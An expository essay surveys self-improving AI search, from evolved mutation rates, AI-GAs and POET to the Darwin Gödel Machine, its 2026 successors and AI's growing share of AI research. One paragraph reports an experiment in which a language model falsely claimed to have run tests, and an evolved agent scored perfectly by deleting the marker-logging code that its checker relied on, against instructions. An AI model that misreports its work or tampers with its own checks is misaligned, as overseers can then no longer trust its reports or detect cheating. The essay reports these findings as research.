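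Ingo Rechenberg's solution was to increase the noise if more than a fifth of the children beat their parent, and reduce it if fewer do. Hans-Paul Schwefel left the choice to selection by including each candidate's noise size, σ, in its genotype. To make a child, the algorithm first multiplies σ by a random factor, typically within about 10% of 1 when there are 100 parameters, and then mutates the parameters with the new σ. A badly chosen σ produces bad children and disappears with them, so tuning σ takes no extra evaluations.

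The weakness is that selection acts on σ according to the children it produces now. Near a local peak, almost every large mutation is harmful, so selection favors small values of σ, and the population loses the large mutations it would need to reach a higher peak. Jeff Clune, Charles Ofria, Richard Lenski and colleagues found this in Avida in 2008. On a smooth landscape, the organisms evolved mutation rates close to the best rate for long-term progress. On rugged landscapes, they evolved rates well below it. Any search that improves itself by selection has this problem, because it can only measure present scores.

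### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune later proposed automating much more than the mutation rate. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to general intelligence. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, such as memory, attention and exploration, and then somebody has to combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. The other route is an AI-generating algorithm, which starts simple and learns as much as possible by itself. It has three parts, which Clune calls pillars:

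- a search for network architectures
- a search for learning algorithms
- automatic generation of the environments in which the learners train

Clune's main evidence is the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first programmed the whole system by hand. Later they designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and let the machine learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks that also learned the features from data did better. Clune expected the design of learning systems to change in the same way. He also relied on the argument from evolution.

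Clune thought this route would probably produce general AI first, but so far the manual route has done better than he expected because it needed fewer parts. People designed the transformer in 2017, and most of the progress since then has come from training larger versions of it on more data. The difficulty of combining hundreds of separate modules has mattered much less than Clune thought it would.

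Clune considered the environments the hardest and least studied of the three parts. They would have to supply a series of graded tasks, and Lehman and Stanley had objected that nobody knows how to plan such a series in advance.

### Courses and walkers that evolve together

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, was an early attempt to generate such a series. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley published it in 2019. Its learners are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker, and its environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. A short list of numbers describes each course. The search works as follows:

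1. Start with a flat course and an untrained walker.
2. Improve each walker on its own course with ES.
3. From time to time, copy the courses whose walkers do well and change the copies slightly. Discard copies that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and prefer the ones that differ most from earlier courses.
4. Regularly try the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

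The fourth step was important. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on one knee. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand up to clear them. When its descendant returned to the flat course, it beat the kneeling walker and replaced it. The original walker still shuffled on one knee after more training on flat ground alone.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the detours were necessary. They took difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on them with the same ES, but the new walkers failed. On a course with wide gaps, for example, a walker learned to stop before the first gap, because falling lowered its score and standing still did not. They also tried a planned curriculum that led from flat ground to the target course in small steps, and it failed on the hardest courses. The intermediate courses that worked did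 not progress steadily from easy to hard, which agrees with Lehman and Stanley's results on novelty search.

The test shows that ES could not solve these courses directly, but another training method might. POET's courses were also limited because people had chosen the kinds of obstacle and the walker's body. A 2020 version used small evolved networks to generate more varied terrain, but it still produced only better walkers.

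### Coding agents that edit their own code

Programs are a much richer search space. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools, such as a file editor. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the surrounding program evolves. Each of the 80 steps works like this:

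1. Choose a parent from an archive that contains every earlier agent still able to edit code.
2. Show another language model the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. This model describes one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces the child.
4. Test the child on ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive and test it on 50 more. The most promising agents get 200 tasks in total.

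An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. By the paper's formula, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%, if neither has children. Once the better agent has ten working children and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

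Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They compared it with three reduced versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks the best agent solved. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a small subset, and on the full set the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
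|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Parent is always the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, parent is always the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive mattered most, because without it one bad edit harmed every later version and the search barely improved on its starting point. In the full SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, much as the lineage that evolved EQU in Avida included a harmful mutation.

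The control in the fourth row tests self-improvement. When the starting agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points, so self-editing accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points gained. That difference is uncertain because a score on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 11 points is only slightly more than two standard errors of the difference. The full run also cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the control cost about $10,000. A control with the same budget would have been fairer.

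The changes were sensible and ordinary. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of whole files, to try a task several times, and to have a language model pick the best attempt. Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search never used, the evolved program solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting program. On Polyglot, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count these as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point is close to nothing. On the same benchmark, the starting program with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the program evolved for 80 steps with o3-mini, the model used in the search.

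One experiment also produced cheating. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it hadn't, so the researchers ran a search that scored agents on avoiding this. The program logged special markers whenever the model used a tool. If a checker found those markers in the model's own text, the model had invented the tool use. After two changes in its lineage, one agent got a perfect score of 2 by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. An honest agent in the same run scored 1.67. The checker was hidden from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when they could see it.

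### Successors in 2026

Several later systems change how the search finds improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) addresses the problem seen with evolved mutation rates, that a good score now doesn't imply good descendants, by judging an agent on the performance of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate it from the few descendants it has tested.

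Other systems make better use of each test. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead compares several agents' attempts at the same task, which helps to distinguish a flaw in the agent from a difficult task. Group-Evolving Agents pools two parents' code changes and logs before writing new instructions, which is a kind of recombination.

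Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Hyperagents* that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the coincidence that improving at coding tasks also improves an agent's ability to edit its own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing itself. They therefore put the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one fully editable program. Their system improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. It also developed a persistent memory and a way to track performance. An editing agent that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks then produced better graders of mathematics solutions, which suggests that it had learned something general about making improvements.

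*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) changes the search strategy instead of the agent. It starts with a loop like AlphaEvolve's, in which a strategy determines which program becomes the parent, which other programs the model sees, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or a change of any kind. Every ten iterations in a run of 100, EvoX checks how much the best score has risen. If it has hardly risen, GPT-5 writes a new strategy based on how earlier ones performed and on the current population.

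In one case study, the programs had to filter noise out of a signal. A fixed strategy of random choices raised the score from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stalled. EvoX began with the same strategy and changed it four times:

| Iteration | New strategy | Main gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refine the single best program | None |
| 40 | Combine programs that are good at different goals | 0.119 |
| 60 | Favour neglected programs and ask for redesigns | 0.056 |
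| 90 | Refine the best programs again | 0.022 |

Refinement did nothing at iteration 20 but helped at iteration 90, because by then the search had found a better kind of program to refine. Across 172 open-ended programming problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of three other open systems. On the mathematical problems, EvoX's leads over AlphaEvolve were tiny. The search strategy mattered less with a stronger model. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, random choices alone made large improvements on one task, planning data transfers between clouds.

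A run of 100 iterations allows at most nine changes of strategy, so nearly all of the skill in choosing them must come from what GPT-5 already knew about search.

### Whether the gains compound

Gains compound if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Suppose doubling a system's ability doubles the speed at which it finds improvements, but each doubling takes k times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the next two take nine months and about seven months, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If k is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the system keeps improving itself.

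Nobody has measured k for these systems. Some evidence suggests that self-editing helps later edits, since 51% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made all the changes. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their own results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. They note that the tasks, the tests, the language model and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

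The fixed model is probably the most important limit. A better file editor helps a model use what it knows, but there are only so many such improvements to find. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues more abstractly that, as long as the model, the data and the test feedback stay the same, one fixed program could simulate the whole system, including every edit it makes to itself. This argument doesn't cover speed, and a self-editing system may still find solutions much sooner. But anything new in principle has to come from outside, for instance from a new model or new tests.

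Evaluation also stays slow and expensive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 children got that far, so these tests accounted for roughly $14,000 of the run's $22,000. An evolved mutation rate adds no evaluation cost, because the same evaluation tests both σ and the parameters.

A benchmark can quickly stop being a useful measure of ability. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. An evolved agent's lead on such a test matters little once a new model can solve nearly all of it.

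### AI's share of AI research

Companies that train language models use their current systems to help build the next ones, and people and agents choose the changes deliberately instead of relying on random variation. The companies call the end point recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve this safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

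Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works without any human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4, where the model does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5.

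In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were good at monitoring training runs but weak at planning experiments and judging results. The heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day on agents, more than a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost.

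It is much less clear how far this speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculated that an eightfold increase in code implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa's estimate and Anthropic's can both be right, because a researcher who works twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing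 evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

Choosing trials deliberately seems to make each one more useful than it is in the evolutionary systems. In an April 2026 experiment at Anthropic, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared the results. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing, they had closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric for the agents, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.
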